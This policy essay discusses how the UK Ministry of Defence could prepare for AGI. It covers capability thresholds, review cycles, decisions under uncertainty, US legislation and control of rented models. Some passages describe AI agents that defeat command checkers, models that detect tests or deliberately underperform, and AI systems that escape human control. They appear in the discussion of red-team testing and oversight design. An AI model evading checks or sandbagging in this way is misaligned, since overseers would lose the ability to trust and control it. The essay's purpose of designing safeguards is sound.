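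Suppose the ministry had decided in early 2025 to control advanced AI mainly by having people read the models' written reasoning, which was then a promising method. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was reporting that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The ministry would have written contracts and trained staff around a safeguard that was becoming less effective.

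David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma is mainly about the harm that may occur while policymakers wait, and Collingridge's dilemma adds the risk that they lose the ability to respond.

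The Royal Navy might design a frigate for a crew of 50 because it expects software to do the work of another 100 people. If the software proves untrustworthy ten years later, the Navy can't simply add 100 people, because the ship has nowhere for them to sleep. Extra cabins would have been fairly cheap to include in the original design, but nobody had evidence then that the ship would need them.

Contracts can also limit a military's control over its AI systems. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a British procurement system built to buy ships, tanks and aircraft, whereas AI can change its behaviour after delivery and depends on rights to data and models. In War on the Rocks, Cole and Wilkinson report "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster about relying on American technology. Britain could therefore find a problem and still depend on a foreign supplier to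 fix it. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, argues that renting a system such as Maven, which the US Army licenses, gives the military less incentive to develop the knowledge it needs to understand and reduce the risks.

Collingridge had little confidence in forecasting and favoured decisions that people could easily reverse. Favouring such decisions is probably the best answer to the worry about committing to the wrong methods. The ministry can leave the choice of method open while protecting its ability to change course, for example by keeping officers who can still plan convoys. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, mentions two other approaches that may reduce the dilemma: early warning systems that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and rules requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release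 it.

A rough calculation helps to separate cheap preparations from expensive ones. Let p be the chance that the system arrives in the period, q the chance that the preparation turns out to be the right kind, L the loss it would then prevent and C its cost. Preparing early is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

If p is 10% and q is one third, the loss, L, has to be at least 30 times the cost. A few spare cabins could meet that threshold, but a £1 billion programme would have to prevent a loss of at least £30 billion. The cost should also include the value of the work the same staff could have done on present agents. Nobody can estimate L well, and a large enough guess would justify almost any programme, so the most defensible preparations are those that would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

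### RAND's work on AGI and national security

Mitre's testimony, given in March 2025, sets out five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- It might suddenly provide a decisive "wonder weapon", such as the ability to find and exploit enough weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences for a crippling first strike.
- It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it widely, for example by favouring forces that hide over forces that search.
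- It might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts how to develop dangerous weapons.
- It might gain enough autonomy to count as an independent actor.
- The race to build it might itself cause instability and conflict.

Of the problems RAND lists, only that of AGI as an independent actor is mainly about controlling one's own systems. Most of the others could arise from an AGI that worked exactly as its owner intended, so a British policy that copied the list would mostly be about strategy. RAND's analysis gives a defence ministry good reason to think about AGI, but it offers less support for the panel's particular concern with assurance and human control.

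RAND does not claim to know when AGI will arrive. Mitre and three colleagues also presented the five problems at Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, calls AGI plausible but its pace deeply uncertain. Mitre's advice to the senators suits that uncertainty. He wanted the government to understand the current technology, experiment with military uses and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

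RAND has been rehearsing such contingencies in a series of "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials, and recommend how the government should respond. An exercise needs only a scenario, so nobody has to commit to a forecast or a method. Planners can learn about their own organisation, for example that two departments each expect the other to take charge, but they learn very little about how AGI would behave.

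### What the word might cost

Some critics think that talk of AGI draws attention away from present harms. Nature made this argument about AI in general in a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Military AI is already causing harm. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement.

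The American defence act that created the AGI steering committee is a cautionary example of a legislature preparing for AGI while relaxing its oversight of the companies that sell AI. Toh points out that the act also raised the contract value above which suppliers must certify their cost data from $2 million to $10 million. It exempted "nontraditional" contractors altogether, a category that would include many technology firms. Nothing suggests that the AGI provision caused the looser cost-data rules, or the reverse.

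There is some evidence against the distraction argument. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public concern, whereas a small policy team also has limited time. The distraction argument is therefore stronger against a large AGI programme than against a sentence naming AGI in a policy.

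Naming AGI might also intensify the race to build it. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with Perry World House, examines whether the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous. If it is, official statements that AGI is approaching could add to the danger by making rivals think they are about to fall behind. A single sentence in British policy would add little to this danger, because Congress has already ordered a policy on AGI and the White House calls all AI "super intelligence". The wording still matters, because a promise to be first to exploit AGI would alarm rivals more than an admission that nobody yet knows how to assure it.

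The panel itself warned against "AI washing" by sellers. A company could advertise an "AGI-ready" planning system, and an official anxious to follow the new policy might pay extra for it. A clear definition of AGI would help, as would a rule that buyers must disregard such labels.

The most serious objection to naming AGI is that it might achieve nothing. The ministry's 2022 strategy already promised to take a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed the promise but found it unclear how the ministry would identify such risks. They suggested an advisory panel of specialists in extreme risks and foresight, because these risks may require different expertise from immediate ones. No such panel appears to be public, although the new AI Expert Advisory Group is supposed to include "frontier" experts.

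The ministry had already named something more alarming than AGI three and a half years before its advisers asked it to recognise AGI. A sentence naming AGI in policy is easy to add, largely because it obliges nobody to do anything. The ethical principles of 2022 had more effect because officials turned them into duties in JSP 936.

### The dispute over speed

The ministry's leaders are more concerned with how quickly the armed forces can adopt existing AI. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, made a case for urgency that did not mention AGI. He argued that the side that spreads and adopts technology faster will win, and he wanted defence to revise its assumptions about AI every six months and accept greater risks where the opportunity is greater. He allowed that progress might be about to stall, but said today's tools could transform warfare anyway.

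He announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which Drone Wars UK says has £100 million to spend. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce has exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". The government also promises that the taskforce will follow strict policies and assurance processes, so the exemptions may not affect the duties in JSP 936. The announcement doesn't list which procedures the taskforce can skip.

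Others have also called for speed. Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* describes a parliamentary report's warning that Britain was not moving fast enough. At an event covered in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, industry figures and a retired senior Army officer claimed there was an ethical imperative to deploy military AI, saying it would deter conflict and stop the country from falling irreversibly behind. The panel made this point more mildly when it asked for a focus on the ethical risks of not using AI.

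Critics argued in October 2026 that safeguards were lagging. Cole and Wilkinson warned that rapid investment without better safeguards could undermine the security it was meant to provide. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) pointed to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Two weeks earlier, in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, Overton (2026) had argued that targeting systems are becoming harder to understand, which raises questions about accountability and the protection of civilians. Asked about regulation that month, the government said in a written answer that it was promoting "safe, legal and ethical" military AI through the United Nations, NATO and other international forums, but it cited no binding rules (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

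Part of the disagreement comes from confusing fast procurement with fast targeting. The ministry could cut two years from a contract and still give an officer ten minutes to examine each target. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that one AI system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that maximum rate, they would make one every 3.6 seconds, which would leave little time for judgement even if the ministry had bought the system carefully.

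Knighton is right that delay is dangerous, because soldiers may die for lack of a tool that their enemy has. But adopting a tool first is an advantage only if the tool works. If a force rushes a targeting system into service and the system mistakes decoys for missile launchers, the enemy benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive AI strategy. On this view, the ministry needs to speed up assurance along with adoption.

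Knighton's six-month rule leads to the same conclusion. JSP 936 promises a review at least every two years, but he would expect the ministry to revise its assumptions about AI four times in that period. Meanwhile, one of the taskforce's first projects will introduce groups of AI agents into planning at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British operations overseas. Such groups are especially hard to test.

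## How to write a policy for systems that may or may not arrive

If the ministry accepts that it should prepare for much more capable AI, it still has to decide when stricter rules will start. For example, one rule might bar AI agents from sending orders directly once they are good enough to defeat the software that checks those orders. Officials could start the rule on a fixed date, when AGI arrives, or when tests show a particular level of ability, known as a capability threshold.

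### A date, a label or a measured ability

Dates are easy to enforce because nobody can dispute whether 1 January 2029 has arrived, and no supplier can delay it. But choosing the date requires a forecast. If agents can defeat the checker by mid-2027, the armed forces will go 18 months without the rule. If that doesn't happen until 2033, the forces will have needlessly given up four years of faster orders.

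A rule that takes effect when AGI arrives doesn't depend on a forecast, but someone has to declare that it has arrived. A supplier facing stricter rules has a reason to deny that its model is AGI, even if it tells investors otherwise. American law doesn't help, because Congress ordered a policy on AGI without defining the term. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the bill to readers.

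Governments also change labels for reasons unrelated to capability. After President Trump told departments to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission stayed the same and its existing programmes continued. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. If a British rule took effect when an ally fielded "super intelligence", the renaming alone could have triggered it.

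Defining AGI helps only partly. In June, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, proposed a definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It covers systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including cyber offence, persuasion, research and self-improvement. A model could outdo every expert at cyber offence but be mediocre at persuasion. Officials might argue for months about whether it was AGI, even though its cyber skill alone would be enough to defeat the checker.

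A capability threshold specifies the ability that matters, so officials don't have to agree on what AGI is. The threshold can still fail. Testers may run out of hard enough tasks, as METR did for tasks longer than 16 hours. A model may detect that it is being tested, or do much better with different software around it. It may cross the threshold a week after one test and stay in service for months before the next. People can also move the threshold when a system they rely on gets close to it.

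A threshold based on measurement can still depend on a forecast. Anthropic, for example, declared its threshold for AI-accelerated progress met because of what it expected from future models, which was probably the cautious choice.

Thresholds are still the best of the three, because testers can correct for many of these faults by testing more often or setting the level lower. Dates work well as a backstop in case nobody runs the tests.

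### What a threshold needs

A usable threshold has a measure, a margin, an owner and an agreed response. The measure specifies what the system has to do, with which tools and in how many attempts, so "advanced cyber capability" is too vague to be one. The owner is a named person who must act on the result and whom the project's managers can't overrule. Officials have to agree the response before the test, because if they negotiate it after a bad result, they will be under pressure from people who want to keep the system.

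The margin is needed because a system keeps improving between tests and while people respond. A rough formula is

trigger = limit / (g × 2^((m + r)/d))

Here the limit is the ability at which existing safeguards fail, m is the months between tests, r is the months the response takes, and d is the doubling time in months. The factor g allows for the system performing better in service than in the test, for example because someone gives it better software.

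Suppose safeguards fail once agents can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Every three months, testers measure the length of task that agents can complete. The response takes five months, and better software could double the measured length. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow fourfold in the eight months that can pass between one test and the end of the response. The trigger should then be 40 / (2 × 4), or 5 hours. If task length doubles every seven months, the trigger should be about 9 hours.

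The best agents had already passed both figures by February 2026, when one had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If a calculation like this puts the trigger below what current systems can do, the ministry should start the response now instead of choosing a higher number. It could also shorten the response by preparing it early. Cutting it from five months to one would raise the trigger at the faster rate from 5 hours to 10, which would let the armed forces use more capable systems before any restriction begins.

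For the convoy agent, whose commands pass through a checker, the rule might read:

> Before a new model enters service, and every two months afterwards, the AI Security Institute will run the agent 299 times on an isolated copy of the logistics network and order it to get a forbidden command past the checker. The test version will have more time and better tools than the version in service. If the agent finds a working flaw in the checker during any run, even without using it, the senior officer who accepted the system's risk will limit the agent to proposing schedules within 24 hours, and transport officers will enter the schedules themselves. The same limit will apply if a test is more than a week late. It will end when engineers have repaired the checker and the agent has completed 299 new runs without finding a flaw.

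If the agent can find a flaw in 1% of runs, 299 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing this. The margin comes from the better tools and from counting flaws that the agent finds but doesn't exploit. The late-test clause uses a date as a backstop. The rule doesn't mention AGI, and would also apply to a narrow model that was good at breaking software.

The response is also manageable, which matters because officers are unlikely to order one that would leave the brigade without supplies. If entering a schedule takes five minutes, 200 schedules a week will take about 17 hours of an officer's time.

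Testing is weakest when a model deliberately holds back. Testers could make holding back harder by training a copy of the model to find flaws and measuring how much it improves, but a supplier may not give its customers the access this requires.

### How far a review cycle falls behind

The ministry promised to review JSP 936, its directive on AI, at least every two years. If an ability doubles every four months, the rate the ministry's leaders gave in June 2026, it grows by a factor of 64 in two years. If it doubles every seven months, which is closer to METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, it grows by a factor of about 11. In general, an ability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months.

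Both doubling times measure the length of software tasks that agents can do. With the factor of 64, if an agent could do a one-hour task when officials wrote the directive, its successor could do a 64-hour task at the next review, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. At the slower rate, the successor could do an 11-hour task.

At the faster rate, the factor is 16 after 16 months and 32 after 20, so even a slightly earlier review would help a lot. To keep growth between reviews to a factor of four, the ministry would need a review every eight months at the faster rate and every 14 months at the slower one. The six-month revisions that the Chief of the Defence Staff wants would limit it to about 2.8 at the faster rate and 1.8 at the slower one.

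The ministry could move the numbers, tests and expiry periods out of the directive and into an annex that a small team revises every six months. A list of approved tests or a threshold of 5 hours will go out of date when models improve, and officials can't rewrite the whole directive twice a year. Duties, such as naming the person who accepts a risk, can stay in the directive because they won't go out of date in the same way.

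Models may still be deployed before the reviews are complete. A Pentagon memo of January 2026, described in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, requires the armed forces to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. That is just long enough for the convoy planner to complete the trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is lower would require simulation, tests before release, or evidence gathered after people had begun to rely on the model.

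### Preparing without knowing the odds

The table below uses invented costs, in millions of pounds. Preparation costs 50 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if a system more capable than the best human experts arrives.

| Choice | Cost if the system arrives | Cost if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |

If p is the probability that the system arrives, doing nothing costs 1,000 × p on average. Preparing always costs 50, so it is cheaper when p is above 5%. If preparation worked only half the time, the break-even probability would be 10%.

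But nobody knows p. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to the Pentagon that progress might be rapid or slow and that the department should prepare for a variety of possibilities (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

A ministry can choose without a probability by comparing regret, the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. If it prepares for a system that never arrives, its regret is the 50 it spent. If it does nothing and the system arrives, its regret is 950, because it lost 1,000 when it could have spent 50. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951, which is to pick the choice with the smallest maximum regret, in this case preparing.

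With two choices and two outcomes, using the rule is equivalent to assuming a 50% chance of arrival, because it favours preparing whenever preparation costs less than half of the possible loss. It would therefore favour a preparation costing 400, which is worthwhile on average only if p is above 40%. Officials who think 50% is far too high shouldn't adopt that assumption by relying on the rule.

The table also omits the option of waiting for a warning. Suppose a warning threshold costs 10 to run and, if the system is coming, gives enough notice four times in five. The ministry pays another 50 to prepare when the warning comes in time, and loses 1,000 when it comes too late or not at all. Its average cost is 250 if the system arrives and 10 if it doesn't.

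On average, the threshold beats doing nothing if p is above about 1.3%, and it beats preparing at once if p is below about 17%. The 5% break-even applied only because the alternative was doing nothing. If the warning worked only half the time, preparing at once would be better above about 8%. How long the ministry can reasonably wait therefore depends heavily on how good its tests are, which is a reason to spend money on them first.

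Minimax regret would still favour immediate preparation, because even the average regret from relying on the threshold is 200 if the system arrives. The disagreement hardly matters when preparation costs 50, but it would matter a great deal for a programme costing billions, and officials should then have to state the probability they are assuming.

### What the United States has done

In July 2025, Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), to create a Pentagon committee on AGI. The defence act that became law that December named the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties.

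In Section 1535 of the act, US Congress put the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. Besides writing a policy on advanced AI, the committee has to:

- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect the department's networks and its future commanders
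- develop a strategy with guardrails for human decision-making and ways for people to override AI
- propose defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI

Congress required the committee to meet at least every three months and to report by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report available to the public. The committee will close at the end of 2027 whether or not AGI has arrived.

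Congress asked for guardrails that preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical", which gives the department wide discretion. It also directed the policy at systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the meaning of "existing" is unclear. If it means existing in December 2025, many models from late 2026 qualify. If it means existing at the time of reading, no system can qualify once it is built.

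Congress set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for establishing the committee. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June, no public material indicated whether the Pentagon had met the deadline or whether the committee had held a meeting. The Pentagon didn't have to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to people with less power to settle disagreements. They consider the 11 months after the report more important, because the committee could then put its findings into practice. But Congress set no further deliverables for those months.

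U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) covers current models. It requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Defense Department uses, including testing procedures and "time periods for validating" models. The department could use that phrase to give test evidence an expiry date. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major systems by 1 January 2028. If capabilities double every four months, they will have grown about 20-fold between the act's passage and the first deadline, and about 70-fold by the second.

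The framework could also miss the systems that matter most. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and be used for more than research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. A campaign-planning agent with 40 users, for example, could do far more damage than a chatbot with 40,000.

Harrigan's amendment comes closest to a policy based on thresholds. It would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by the abilities that matter most for security, such as cyber skill, autonomy and strategic deception, and use those tiers in its purchasing. It would also require war games, crisis response plans, and a search for gaps in the department's legal authority. The amendment begins to provide a measure and a response, but no margin. Harrigan proposed adding the section at the end of Subtitle B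 of Title II, but the compromise text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists no section on AGI in that subtitle.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the 2027 act, by contrast, would set requirements that apply whether or not AGI arrives, the Arms Control Association reports. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to let people intervene or shut them down, and record how they select targets. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and the Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work "against adaptive adversaries".

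That office might struggle to do so. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Staffing has partly recovered, but the department's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, found a similar problem in the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, that office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's coordinating council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four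 parts of the department told the GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address its own staffing needs, and the department agreed. With three people, the office can't follow that many uses closely, let alone apply thresholds to each. Filling the other seven posts would probably improve human control more than writing another definition of AGI.

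### What Britain has promised

The Ministry of Defence leaders' letter of June 2026 doesn't mention AGI, although it describes AI models as "surpassing PhD-level intelligence". It gives no date for the new Defence Strategic Approach to AI. It promises a rolling brief on frontier AI, covering what the models can do, what adversaries intend and how Britain and its partners compare.

The brief could work as an early warning system, but the letter attaches no threshold or response to it. If one edition reported that agents had learned to defeat a common safeguard, an official who read it would have no duty to act. Adding a page that lists each threshold, the latest result and the person who must act would fix this with little effort.

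The leaders also committed to work with the AI Security Institute to "explore" ways of rapidly evaluating "any model, from any supplier for any task". Exploring is a modest commitment to a very ambitious goal. The goal makes sense if someone first states the task and the conditions, but it can't mean one test that clears a model for everything.

### Who controls a rented model

A threshold is useful only if the ministry can carry out the response, and this depends on who may inspect, update, restrict or withdraw the model. The usual position, before any special contract terms, is roughly this:

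| Arrangement | Inspect | Update | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier runs the model on its own computers | Supplier | Supplier | Both | Both |
| Supplier's model runs on a military network | Mostly supplier | Supplier provides, ministry installs | Both | Ministry, though the supplier can end support |
| Ministry holds its own copy of an open model | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry |

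An open model gives the ministry the most control but makes it responsible for finding and fixing faults. In the other two cases, an unannounced update can make test evidence out of date. At a hearing in May, Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials that they had to manage AI companies "even though you do not control the things that go on" inside them, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

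The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether the company could restrict how the military used Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 the Pentagon issued an ultimatum, which included a threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Grantham-Philips (2026) explains the law in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

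In May the department agreed with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The dispute with Anthropic was still going on in October, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company shouldn't be able to veto the lawful decisions of an elected government, and a commander can't base plans on a model that may become unavailable. But a use can be lawful in principle even though nobody has shown that the model is reliable for it, and the supplier may know this best. In that case, the supplier's limits work like an operating envelope, and a department that removes them has to set its own.

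Withdrawal is hard for the customer too. Maven reportedly still used Claude when the war with Iran began, days after the ultimatum. Because Britain's leaders want Washington's help in getting access to American frontier models, a dispute between an American company and its own government could also leave Britain without a model it had no complaint about.

A Senate bill from Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon about past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, according to Vincent. They would also have to report security incidents such as stolen models within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material. The bill would not give the Pentagon a right to inspect, and the supplier would largely judge what is material. A British contract could go further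 by requiring notice of every update, access for testers, and a frozen copy of the model that the ministry may keep using for a year if the supplier withdraws.

### What to do whether or not AGI arrives

Most of the useful preparations for AGI would also be worth making for the AI agents that armed forces are already buying. These include setting thresholds, securing contract rights, recording near misses, having enough staff to run these measures, and keeping officers who can work without the software. The ministry's leaders have promised to include AI in all major exercises, which would be good occasions for unannounced switch-offs and planted errors.

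War games and crisis plans cost little and can be useful even if AGI never arrives. For example, a plan for coordinating with AI companies and data centres in an emergency would also help if a narrow model caused a serious cyberattack.

Other measures make sense only if something like AGI is coming. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of a central, highly secure project to build AGI, and consider protecting the most dangerous AI systems with methods borrowed from the handling of nuclear secrets. These ideas are inexpensive to study but would be very expensive to carry out, so carrying them out should wait for stronger evidence or for an explicit probability high enough to justify the cost.

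Cutting staff in the expectation of better AI relies on the same forecast, though officials may not think of it that way. The June letter includes a plan to set out the future mix of people "under increased automation". If the Army dismisses its transport officers because it expects agents to be able to replace them by 2029, it will be badly short of transport officers if the agents turn out to be unreliable. It could use a threshold here too, keeping each post until an agent has done that job in service, under realistic conditions, for long enough to show that the brigade can manage without the officer.
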